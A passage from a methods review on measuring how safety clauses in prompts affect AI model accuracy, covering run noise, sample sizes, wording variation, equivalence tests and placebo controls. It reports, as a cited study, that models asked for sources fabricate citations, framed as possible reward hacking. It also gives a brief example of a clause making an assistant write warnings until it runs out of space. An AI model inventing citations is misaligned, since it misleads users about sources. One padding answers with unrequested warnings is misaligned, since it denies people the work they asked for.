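A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of items or wordings. Miller gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

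The limit can be much lower in practice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. An intraclass correlation is the share of variance in individual results that comes from stable differences between items, so repeated runs could remove at most 41% of the variance for one model and 5% for another.

Both figures describe single scores, though. Pairing two scores on the same items removes the variation in difficulty they share, but not run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many pairs of models that run noise usually exceeded item sampling error in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical paired difference had a standard error of about 4 points with one run and 1 to 2 points after averaging over many. Two prompts for the same model should give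 more similar results than two different models do, so repeated runs are probably even more useful in a clause-cost study.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run noise. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time, temperature zero turns that into 100%, and a 40% question becomes 0%. The run noise disappears, but the items differ more from one another, which can triple the remaining variance. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, agree. Item sampling error dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

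Temperature zero does not make the output fully repeatable either. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the system processes together. In one of the paper's examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two responses diverged from there. Users of a commercial service cannot control this, because the provider groups their requests with other customers' requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this grouping as a main cause of the variation.

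Yuan and colleagues ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, accuracy on MATH500 had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points across these configurations. The standard deviation reached 9.15 points on AIME'24, but that test has only 30 competition problems, each worth 3.3 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished. A developer who tests the prompt with the clause on different hardware from the prompt without it could therefore mistake a rounding effect for a clause cost.

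*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, views temperature zero more favourably. It accepts that some randomness remains but argues that this affects only the few items where the model is nearly equally likely to choose either of two options. That is plausible for short answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, and that longer answers were more exposed to this effect because they contain more tokens.

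The argument fails for longer coding tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development agents, includes two configurations that should give identical first attempts, because a simulated user steps in only after the first attempt fails. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still changed between pass and fail for one model, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another. The 24 discordant items in the office-assistant example were 12% of its total, so run noise alone could have produced all of them. If changes are equally likely in both directions, 113 changes in 980 tasks would move the overall score by about 1.1 points.

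### Long agent tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of run noise in agents. They ran three open models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and repeated each of 12 configurations ten times. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 2 points. If each arm of a clause test has a run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is as large as the cost in the office-assistant example. Averaging ten runs per arm reduces that to 0.7 points.

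Setting the temperature to zero did not make these agents more consistent, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average success rate in the simpler harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the agent followed a different strategy. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives a similar explanation for conversations, where small differences compound from turn to turn. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on a long expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

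Agents that keep a memory break an assumption behind the variance formula. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested web-browsing agents based on GPT-5-mini, with three identical runs per setting. Without memory, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points on 180 GitLab tasks and ranged from 0.6 to 6.7 points on the other groups of tasks. They then added one of two methods that make the agent write notes after each task and consult them later. The largest gap with memory was 10.4 points, though that is a difference of five tasks out of 48. The standard deviation rose in 17 of 24 cases and fell in only five, although three runs give such a rough estimate that the individual increases mean little.

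The formula divides run noise by n on the assumption that chance affects each item separately. If the agent has a memory, one unlucky note early in a run can affect every later task. Part of the run noise then shrinks only with more complete runs, not with more tasks per run. The effect of a memory can also depend on task order. On WebArena, the benchmark that includes the GitLab tasks, one of the memory methods raised average performance by 1.5 points in the default order and lowered it by 4.5 points when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks. A clause test on such an agent should therefore use the same task order in both arms.

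When each wording runs only once, as in the study by Romanou and colleagues, run noise can also be mistaken for wording noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling from the same model. If several wordings, each run once on an agent benchmark, produce scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and run noise alone would produce 1.5, the wordings account for only √(2² − 1.5²), or about 1.3 points.

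## How many test items and wordings does a study need?

If the prompts with and without a safety clause give different results on 10% of test items, a study needs about 2,000 items to reliably detect a 2-point drop in score from the clause, and about 7,800 to detect a 1-point drop. Showing that the drop is less than 2 points takes about 1,550 items if the true drop is zero, and many more if it isn't. These figures apply to a comparison of two exact prompts. A claim about the clause's effect however a developer phrases it also requires testing several wordings, and adding items can't make up for having too few wordings.

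### Items

If lost and gained items count as +1 and −1, as in the office-assistant example, the average difference is the true cost, d, and the average squared difference is the discordance rate, q (the share of items that are discordant). The variance is therefore q − d², and with n items the standard error of the measured cost is

SE = √[(q − d²) / n].

A result is significant at the 0.05 level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Repeated studies would give results scattered around d, and 80% of them would fall above d − 0.84 SE. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the significance threshold, so d − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, or d = 2.80 SE. Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

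n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (q − d²) / d²,

where z_α/2 is 1.96, z_β is 0.84 and the squared sum is about 7.85. The table shows the result for 80% power. The last column is for a study that gives each prompt its own separate items, with an accuracy of 80% in both arms.

| True cost | q = 0.05 | q = 0.10 | q = 0.20 | Unpaired, items per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 | 6,300 |
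| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 | 25,100 |

Halving the score difference a study needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of items required, and doubling the discordance rate roughly doubles it. Miller uses a more general version of the formula. In Miller's example, the differences have a variance of 1/9, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

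By the same relation, an existing test's minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times its standard error, which for the office assistant is 2.80 × 2.45, or about 6.9 points. If a result only just reaches p = 0.05, the study had about half the items needed to detect an effect of that size, since (1.96/2.80)² is 0.49. Kotawala makes this point about the 0.46-point gap on HellaSwag, where even 10,042 items are only about half the number needed.

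Pairing saves a lot of work. For a 2-point cost at q = 0.10, both prompts answer the same 1,950 items, which makes 3,900 responses. The unpaired study needs 12,600. Across 40 comparisons of open models, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of one prompt should agree more often than two models do, so the saving for a clause test is probably larger. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.)

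A researcher can easily get the paired figure wrong by taking the answer for two separate groups from G*Power, R's pwr package or Cohen's textbook formula and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two scores. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 items when the right number is 1,028. The calculation is wrong because it includes the variance of only one arm, when a difference includes the variance of both.

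The formula also uses q, the rate of discordant items, and a developer can only estimate it roughly from a pilot. For the office assistant, 24 of 200 items were discordant, a rate of 12% with a 95% interval from 7.5% to 16.5%. Detecting a 2-point drop in score could therefore take from about 1,500 to 3,200 items.

Studies that use the exact version of McNemar's test need slightly more items. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, designed for 80% power, the exact test had a median power of 76%, and reaching 80% takes about 10% more items. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, calculates the exact test's power from the number of discordant pairs. With 20 pairs, the test reaches 80% power only if the true split is at least 80% to 20%. A split of 75% to 25% needs about 30 pairs. Readers can use these figures to quickly check a published clause cost, as long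 as the paper reports its discordant pairs.

### Repeated runs

If items are scarce, a study can run each one several times. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7.5.

Extra runs of each item reduce only run noise, so how much they help a clause test depends on how much of the discordance is run noise. A developer can measure this by running the same prompt twice and counting the items that change. Suppose 8% of items change between identical runs, and 10% differ between the prompts with and without the clause. Run noise then contributes 0.08 to the variance, and real differences in the clause's effect from item to item contribute about 0.02.

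| Runs per item and prompt | Items to detect 2 points | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 780 | 6,200 |
| 10 | 540 | 10,800 |

With a fixed number of responses, it is therefore better to add new items than to repeat runs of the same ones. Repeated runs make sense when an item takes far more work to build than to run, as with agent tasks that need their own simulated environment.

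*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes choosing the number of runs by running 100 random items ten times each, then picking a number that makes the remaining run noise small compared with the variation between items. That rule is for the score of a single model. A clause test should compare run noise with the variation in the clause's cost, which is normally much smaller than the variation in difficulty, so the same rule would require more runs.

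Repeated runs also help when the result for each item matters, such as when a developer wants to know which requests a model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority result of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Three runs raised that to 95%.

### Wordings

To generalize beyond two exact prompts, the study has to allow for wording noise. If each arm has W independently worded prompts, and accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ_w, the earlier variance decomposition adds 2σ_w²/W to the error. The condition for 80% power becomes

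q/n + 2σ_w²/W = d² / 7.85.

For a 2-point cost, the right-hand side is 0.51 in squared percentage points. If σ_w is 1 point, three wordings per arm contribute 0.67, which exceeds that limit, so a study with three wordings can't detect a 2-point cost at 80% power however many items it uses. Four wordings contribute 0.50, just under the limit, and the study would need about 104,000 items. With ten wordings, it would need about 3,200.

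This calculation keeps the item term at q/n regardless of the number of wordings, which is correct if the developer divides the items among the wordings so that each item is answered under only one wording per arm. Ten wordings then require no more responses per item than one. She would give 320 items to each pair of prompts and collect 6,400 responses in total.

She could instead run every item under every wording. Part of the item term would then shrink as well, so she would need fewer items. If 0.02 of the variance comes from the clause's effect varying between items, and the other 0.08 shrinks with the number of wordings, about 900 items would be enough, but they would take 18,000 responses. Dividing the items among the wordings takes fewer responses, so it is the better choice unless new items are hard to get.

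Using the same base prompt in both arms reduces wording noise, and the reduction grows with ρ, the correlation between the arms. The table gives the number of items needed to detect a 2-point cost when q = 0.10 and σ_w = 1 point.

| Wordings | Independent arms | Shared base, ρ = 0.5 | Shared base, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible | 3,200 |
| 2 | impossible | 104,000 | 2,400 |
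| 3 | impossible | 5,700 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 104,000 | 3,900 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 9,100 | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 2,000 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a single shared base does as well as ten independent wordings per arm. But a developer can't tell from one base prompt which column applies.

The figures for small numbers of wordings are also too optimistic, because they are calculated as if σ_w were known, while a real study has to estimate it from a few scores. Where wording noise dominates, the significance threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.1 with ten independent wordings per arm, and to about 2.4 with four.

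To detect a cost of d points, a study needs at least 15.7 σ_w²/d² independent wordings per arm, rounded up, where σ_w is the wording noise in points. This minimum grows with the square of the noise. If σ_w is 2 points, the top of the range for ordinary rewordings, a study would need at least 16 wordings to detect a 2-point cost. If σ_w is half a point, two wordings and about 3,900 items would be enough.

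### Choosing the number of wordings

A more direct way to choose W is to measure how quickly the average score settles down as wordings are added. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, turned this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error and a probability of exceeding it. They suggest 1 point and 10%.
2. Define the set of rewordings, for example different instructions, option orders and separators.
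3. Run one reference model on a large number of them (they used 100) and treat its average as the true value. Then draw many smaller subsets and find the smallest size whose averages nearly always fall within the acceptable error. The same check applies to the variance.
4. Run every model of interest on a random sample of rewordings of that size, and report the distribution of its scores.

Lior and colleagues tried this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three tests. The number of rewordings needed varied with the model and the test. On MMLU, the standard deviation of a model's scores across rewordings ranged from under 1 point to almost 6. By the normal approximation, a study that wants its average score to fall within 1 point of the true average 90% of the time needs 3 wordings if the standard deviation is 1 point, 11 if it is 2 and about 85 if it is 5.6.

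The third step is expensive. The reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, cost $420 to run, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the other four. A smaller model may be enough, since Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many rewordings as the larger Llama model, so its number was a safe upper limit. The subsets come from the same 100 rewordings that define the true value, so the error falls to zero at 100 by construction. If the procedure gives a number close to 100, the real requirement may be higher.

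The procedure estimates a single score, but a clause test measures the difference between two. If the two arms are worded independently, the error in that difference is √2 times as large. A developer should instead compute the score difference with and without the clause under each base wording, then apply the third step to those differences. This would also account for any wording effects that cancel between the arms. Lior and colleagues did not study how the number of test items affects the answer, which matters here because with few items, run noise can be mistaken for wording noise.

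*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used ReliableEval's rewording method on 222 of its 236 questions, producing up to ten versions of each and 2,131 prompts per model in total. Because it reworded each question separately, it is a poor template for testing system prompts, where one rewording affects every item.

Two other methods address the same problem. PromptEval, from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates a model's performance over a large set of prompts from a limited number of responses, using the responses for each prompt and item to improve the estimates for the others. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies generalizability theory, which uses the separate variance components to predict how reliable an average over a given number of models and prompts would be. A developer could use such a prediction to decide whether five more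 wordings are worth testing.

### Clustered items

The sample-size formula assumes that items are independent. Test sets often contain groups of similar items, such as several questions about one passage or many tickets made from one template, and these provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

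In a clause test, the question is whether the clause's cost is similar within a group. Kotawala multiplies the required number of items by a design effect,

DE = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average group size and ICC is the intraclass correlation of the item-by-item differences. If a developer makes ten tickets from each template and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 1,950 items for a 2-point cost become about 3,700.

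Safety clauses seem especially likely to produce this kind of clustering. A clause about confirming deletions mostly affects tasks that involve deletion. If those tasks come from three or four templates, the estimate of that effect rests on only three or four independent cases. Kotawala's comparisons of models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, show how much the effect of clustering can vary. Grouping the questions by subject gave a median design effect of 1.88, but for one pair of models it was 31.5. That pair differed by 6.6 points overall, with the gap concentrated in certain subjects. Accounting for the clustering raised the number of items needed to compare them from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

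Mandujano Reyes models groups by giving each group and each question its own difficulty. These difficulties cancel when two prompts are tested on the same items, so the model can miss an effect of the clause that varies between groups. The remedy is a random slope for the group, written `(1 + clause | group)` in the notation used earlier for base prompts.

### Several clauses or models

If ten clauses have no effect, a developer who tests each at the 0.05 level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰, for independent tests). The chance is usually a little lower because the tests share a baseline. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes with four equally good models and six pairwise tests, at least one false positive appeared 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests.

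The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It brought the rate in that simulation down to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

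Such corrections often change the conclusions. In a real comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, Mandujano Reyes found 5 of 15 pairwise differences significant before correction and 3 afterwards. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that runs paired tests, applies corrections and computes group-based intervals from a table of item results. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 possible comparisons. The test had to be unpaired because the item-level results were not public, and more of the gaps might have been significant with a paired test.

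Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of items needed. For ten clauses, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and detecting a 2-point drop at q = 0.10 takes about 3,300 items instead of 1,950. For 40 tests, Kotawala gives a 2.11-fold increase. The library's standard power calculation treats the two arms as independent, so its simulation option, which accepts a correlation between them, is the better choice for planning a clause test.

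A correction protects against wrongly declaring a clause costly, but it also makes real costs easier to miss.

### Ruling out a cost

As the office-assistant example showed, a non-significant result doesn't show that a safety clause doesn't harm performance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against the same mistake in claims that a compressed model is as good as the original.

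Showing that a clause causes only a negligible drop in accuracy requires reversing the usual burden of proof. The developer first chooses an equivalence bound, Δ, the largest drop she is willing to treat as negligible. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the true drop is at least Δ, and the data must provide enough evidence to reject it. An equivalence test also checks that the clause doesn't raise accuracy by Δ or more, usually through two one-sided tests (TOST). A non-inferiority test is normally enough, because a gain in accuracy is no reason to remove a safety clause.

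A confidence interval shows whether a clause passes each test. At the 5% level, a clause passes the non-inferiority test if the upper end of the 90% interval for its cost is below Δ, and the equivalence test if the whole interval is between −Δ and Δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, uses the 95% interval, which is stricter.

The sample-size formula changes in two places. The test is one-sided, so 1.64 replaces 1.96, and the distance to be detected is now Δ − d, the gap between the bound and the true cost:

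n = (z_α + z_β)² (q − d²) / (Δ − d)².

The table gives the items needed to rule out a 2-point cost with 80% power at q = 0.10.

| True cost | With the 90% interval | With the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,550 | 1,960 |
| 0.5 points | 2,750 | 3,490 |
| 1 point | 6,180 | 7,840 |
| 1.5 points | 24,700 | 31,300 |

If the true cost is zero, a full equivalence test using the 90% interval requires about 2,140 items. The figures again apply only to the two exact prompts being compared. With ten independent wordings per arm and wording noise of 1 point, the 1,550 items in the first row increase to about 2,240.

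A study planned on the assumption that the clause doesn't lower scores will often fail to show that the drop is within the bound if the true drop is 1 point, even though 1 point is within the bound. Such a result is inconclusive, like that of the office-assistant test, and isn't evidence that the clause lowers scores by a large amount.

**Choosing the bound.** The developer has to set the bound before collecting data, or she can pick one that her result satisfies. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises tying it to something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known noise floor. A noise floor seems a poor choice for a safety clause, because a noisier test would then justify a larger bound. It would be better to base the bound on how many extra failures the protection is worth. If an assistant handles 10,000 legitimate tasks a day, a 2-percentage-point bound means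 accepting up to 200 more failures a day.

Bounds for negligible differences can be far too loose when borrowed from other fields. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a bound of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. At 80% accuracy, individual right-or-wrong results have a standard deviation of 40 points, so a bound of 0.2 standard deviations would treat an 8-point loss as negligible.

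*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows that passing an equivalence test can establish little. It reports results consistent with equivalence within 5 points, but 5 points was also the threshold for the effect the test was meant to exclude, so an effect of that size remains possible. The test also used only three runs per condition. The paper acknowledges both problems and suggests a paired test on its 5,000 individual items as a stronger design.

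If nobody set a bound in advance, a study can report the smallest bound its data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a measure of models' self-knowledge. For the office assistant, that bound is 2 + 1.645 × 2.45, or 6.0 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible. The developer could say that the clause probably lowers the score by less than 6 points, but not that it is equivalent to having no clause.

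### Exaggerated costs

Small studies miss most real costs and exaggerate the ones they find. With a standard error of 2.4 points, about the same as in the office-assistant test, an estimate must be at least 4.7 points from zero (1.96 × 2.4) to be significant. If the true cost is 1 point, every significant estimate is either at least 4.7 times the true cost or has the wrong sign. The table shows what to expect for different true costs, using the normal approximation.

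| True cost | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 5.7 points | 12% |
| 2 points | 13% | 5.9 points | 2% |
| 5 points | 55% | 6.7 points | under 0.1% |
| 7 points | 83% | 7.7 points | under 0.1% |

In a study of this size, the average statistically significant estimate barely depends on the true cost, so a developer who reads that a clause lowers scores by 6 points has learned little about whether the true cost is 1 point or 5. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the literature will contain many such overestimates, and averaging them won't remove the bias.

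Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, found this pattern in video question answering, where researchers often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. Lin compared several ways of choosing which video frames a model sees, first on 200 questions and then on all 900. Three of the four differences were larger on the small set, by a factor of up to 3.8, and the fourth changed sign. One method's gain over evenly spaced frames shrank from 6.5 points to 1.7. The minimum detectable effect with 200 questions was 8 to 10 points.

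Lin's use of the 200 questions during development also explains some of that shrinkage, because the system's notes on which methods worked came from results on them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related bias that arises when prompts are chosen for high scores on the same items used to evaluate them. But Lin also drew 20,000 random sets of 200 from the 900 questions, which removes any advantage of the original set. In 35.8% of these sets, the measured effect had the opposite sign from the effect on all 900.

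## Which controls separate the clause's content from the act of changing the prompt?

A drop in accuracy after a developer adds a safety clause may come from the clause's content or merely from the change to the prompt. A placebo clause, neutral text in the same place, is the most direct way to isolate the effect of the content. But in several experiments the supposedly neutral text affected the model too. No-op edits, paraphrases and changes of position each rule out a different explanation, so a careful study combines them with a placebo.

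### Placebo clauses

A placebo clause matches the safety clause in length, grammatical form and position, but has no bearing on the tasks. The study then compares accuracy with no added text, with the placebo and with the safety clause. The drop from no text to placebo estimates the effect of adding a sentence of that kind, and the drop from placebo to safety clause estimates the effect of the content. The placebo rules out length as an explanation for the second drop, but chance effects of phrasing could still contribute to it because the two clauses use different words.

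Research on self-repair, where a model retries a program that failed its tests, has used a placebo prompt to separate the effect of a prompt's content from the effect of changing the prompt. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave three small code models four new attempts at each of 290 cases that eight earlier attempts had failed to solve. One prompt showed the model its failed program and facts from running it. The placebo prompt kept the program, the template and the number of bullet points, but replaced the facts with generic text. The prompt with facts solved a net 15 more cases than the placebo and 18 more than a prompt with the failed program alone, so most of the gain came from the facts.

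Discarding the failed program and starting again solved 26 cases, as many as the prompt with facts. A placebo tests whether content matters within a given format, but a plain baseline is needed to tell whether the whole addition is worth having. İşcan also lists features that the placebo did not match, including exact length and vocabulary.

In a follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), İşcan tested repair prompts from a program that learned from the model's errors as it went. They solved 10 of 40 hard cases, compared with 7 for a frozen version of the same program. A placebo with the same layout but no error information solved 12, and one with errors from a different problem solved 8. İşcan had set the requirement in advance that the learned prompts beat the frozen version by at least 3 cases and each placebo by at least 5. They met only the first requirement, so without the placebos the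 method would have looked like a success. In each comparison, only 6 to 8 cases were solved by one prompt and not the other. That is too few to show that the error information was useless, and İşcan doesn't claim it was.

By the same double requirement, a developer should blame a safety clause's content only if accuracy is lower with the clause than with no added text and also lower than with the placebo. İşcan's mismatched errors suggest a further control, a safety clause about a hazard that never arises in the tasks, such as medicine doses in an office assistant. This would test whether cautious language in general lowers accuracy.

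### Why neutral text is hard to write

İşcan's first placebo omitted the programming task itself, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. İşcan found the mistake in a pilot run and corrected it before the main test.

A less obvious problem is that the control itself can lower scores. In *PROMPT*, Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which way the E-shaped letters on an eye chart were facing. A full prompt with a rule for reading the letters scored 98.6%, a matched control without the rule scored 50.1%, and a minimal prompt scored 74.8%. The rule appears to add 48.5 points when the full prompt is compared with the control, but the full prompt beat the minimal one by only 23.8. The control kept the rest of the full prompt's structure, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this structure suppressed strategies the model would otherwise have used. In a test of a safety clause,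 a control that lowered scores would make the clause's content appear to reduce performance less than it does.

Irrelevant text can also distract a model. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) added an instruction-free regulatory notice to every step of a financial simulation. The notice changed the model's behaviour slightly (p = 0.041), though the real instructions had about ten times the effect. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models saw worked solutions to unrelated problems before answering. Of 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer from those solutions. A placebo clause is far shorter than a set of worked solutions, but it should still contain no numbers or names that a model could give as an answer.

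A control that matches a clause in one respect can differ from it in another. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) matched length exactly by repeating a neutral phrase until it had as many words as the text it replaced, but the result is unlike any real instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a more natural control, a reminder to give a clear, properly formatted choice. That suited a study of the model's internal activity, but in a clause test the reminder might raise the score by making answers easier to read.

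A reasonable compromise is an instruction whose condition never arises. For "Confirm with the user before deleting any file", a placebo could be "Use nautical miles when describing any sea voyage". Both are eight-word commands with a condition, and an office assistant rarely describes voyages. "Confirm with the user before repainting any wall" would be closer in wording, but it might lead the model to ask for confirmation elsewhere, and comparing the clause with this placebo would then understate the clause's effect. Any single placebo may have quirks, so a study should use several.

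### Answer length

Any instruction may change how much a model writes, and longer answers leave more room for errors and are more likely to reach a length limit. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, faced a similar problem, because a request for sources might lead models to invent citations simply by making their answers longer. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 open models under four prompts. One asked for at least two citations, and another asked for a thorough answer of comparable length without mentioning sources.

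Among the nine models that had received further training after their initial training on text, an estimated 34% of answers to the plain question contained a fabricated citation, compared with 45% when the prompt asked for length and 74% when it asked for citations. The request for length therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 40-point rise, and the remaining 28 points are specific to citations.

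These figures use a corrected scoring method. The original method accepted some citations as real without a second check, and it put the citation-specific part at only 12.6 points. Both results exceed the 5-point threshold Naboulsi set in advance, but the size of the effect depends heavily on scoring, and prompt controls cannot correct scoring errors.

A length-matched arm in a clause test would help explain how a clause lowers performance, but it should not replace the main comparison. If a clause makes the assistant write warnings until it runs out of space, the clause has caused the lost answers, and subtracting the effect of length would hide that.

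### No-op edits

A no-op edit is a change to the prompt that should not alter behaviour, such as replacing a word with a synonym or adding a blank line. A developer can score many such edits to measure how much accuracy varies when nothing of substance has changed. The developer can then compare the clause's apparent drop in accuracy with this spread, called a null distribution, to test whether the drop is only run noise and ordinary sensitivity to editing.

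Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, applied this idea to models that train on their own output. They put an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained models. In one comparison of two runs on 200 maths problems at temperature zero, the unchanged model appeared to learn 6 problems and lose 9. Because they changed nothing between the runs, this control captures run noise but not wording noise. A clause test needs edits to the prompt to capture both.

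One null measurement is not enough. Xu and colleagues measured how often a previously unsolved problem appeared newly solved, which required at least two correct samples. A single comparison of the untrained model with itself gave a rate of zero, but the rate was 5.8% across all 110 ordered pairs of 11 evaluations. With four evaluations, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four were used. With nine, it stayed within 2 percentage points of the full result, though some of that stability is automatic because the nine make up most of the eleven.

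For a clause, suppose m prompts with no-op edits have a mean score M and a standard deviation s. If the clause affected accuracy no more than another no-op edit, its score would fall within

M ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

If m no-op edits to the prompt give roughly normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, another no-op edit will score within t × s × √(1 + 1/m) of their mean 95% of the time. Here t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in s. If s is 1.5 points, adding the clause must move the score more than 5.3 points from that mean to stand out from 4 no-op edits, 3.6 points with 9 and 3.2 points with 19.

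No-op edits are usually smaller than a new sentence, so they may understate the noise from adding one. They also don't control for length, and someone has to judge whether each edit preserves the meaning. A good placebo clause is in effect a no-op edit of the same length as the safety clause, so a set of placebos can provide both a null distribution and a control for length.

### Other wordings and positions

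Testing several paraphrases of the clause and of the surrounding prompt guards against a result that depends on one unlucky phrase or combination. It doesn't control for added length, because every version of the clause makes the prompt longer. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should check that each paraphrase of the clause has the same trigger, action and exceptions.

*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a study of how repeated words affect models' answers, tried three equivalent templates. The measured effect ranged from −0.32 to −0.27 in an instruction-trained Llama model and from −0.04 to +0.01 in its base version. The difference between the models did not vary significantly with the template (p = 0.33). That test is weak evidence with only three templates, but the narrow ranges are persuasive evidence that the choice of template had little influence on the effect.

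Position could matter because a clause at the end of a prompt is the last thing the model reads, or because it displaces another instruction from that place. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested one answer-formatting instruction in the system message, before the question, after the question, and in every combination of these positions. Across seven models and 300 medical questions, average accuracy was 60.9% without the instruction. With one copy, it was 60.4% in the system message, 59.6% before the question, and 60.6% after it. Placement had no significant effect on accuracy. The share of answers that passed all eight format checks varied more, from 88.8% to 92.6%.

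Lavrenko's second copies also control for length, since they add text without new content. Average accuracy was 60.21% with either one or two copies, although the text before the answer was 7.5% longer with two.

A study can rotate position by placing the clause early in some prompts and late in others, always with the placebo in the same place as the clause. The average cost then doesn't depend on a single position. However, it may differ from the cost at the position the developer intends to use, and a small study can't estimate the cost at each position separately.

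### Several clauses together

Clauses can greatly reduce accuracy in combination even if neither does so alone. Suppose an agent has four steps for a task that needs three, and each of two clauses uses one step. Adding either clause to an empty prompt doesn't reduce accuracy, but adding both makes the agent fail every time. A developer who removes one clause at a time from the full prompt will see accuracy recover completely either time, and may blame each clause for the whole loss.

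A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination, which takes four prompts for two clauses and 16 for four. Write a₁₀ for the accuracy with clause A alone, a₀₁ with clause B alone, a₁₁ with both and a₀₀ with neither. Then

average cost of A = ½[(a₀₀ − a₁₀) + (a₀₁ − a₁₁)]

interaction = (a₀₁ − a₁₁) − (a₀₀ − a₁₀).

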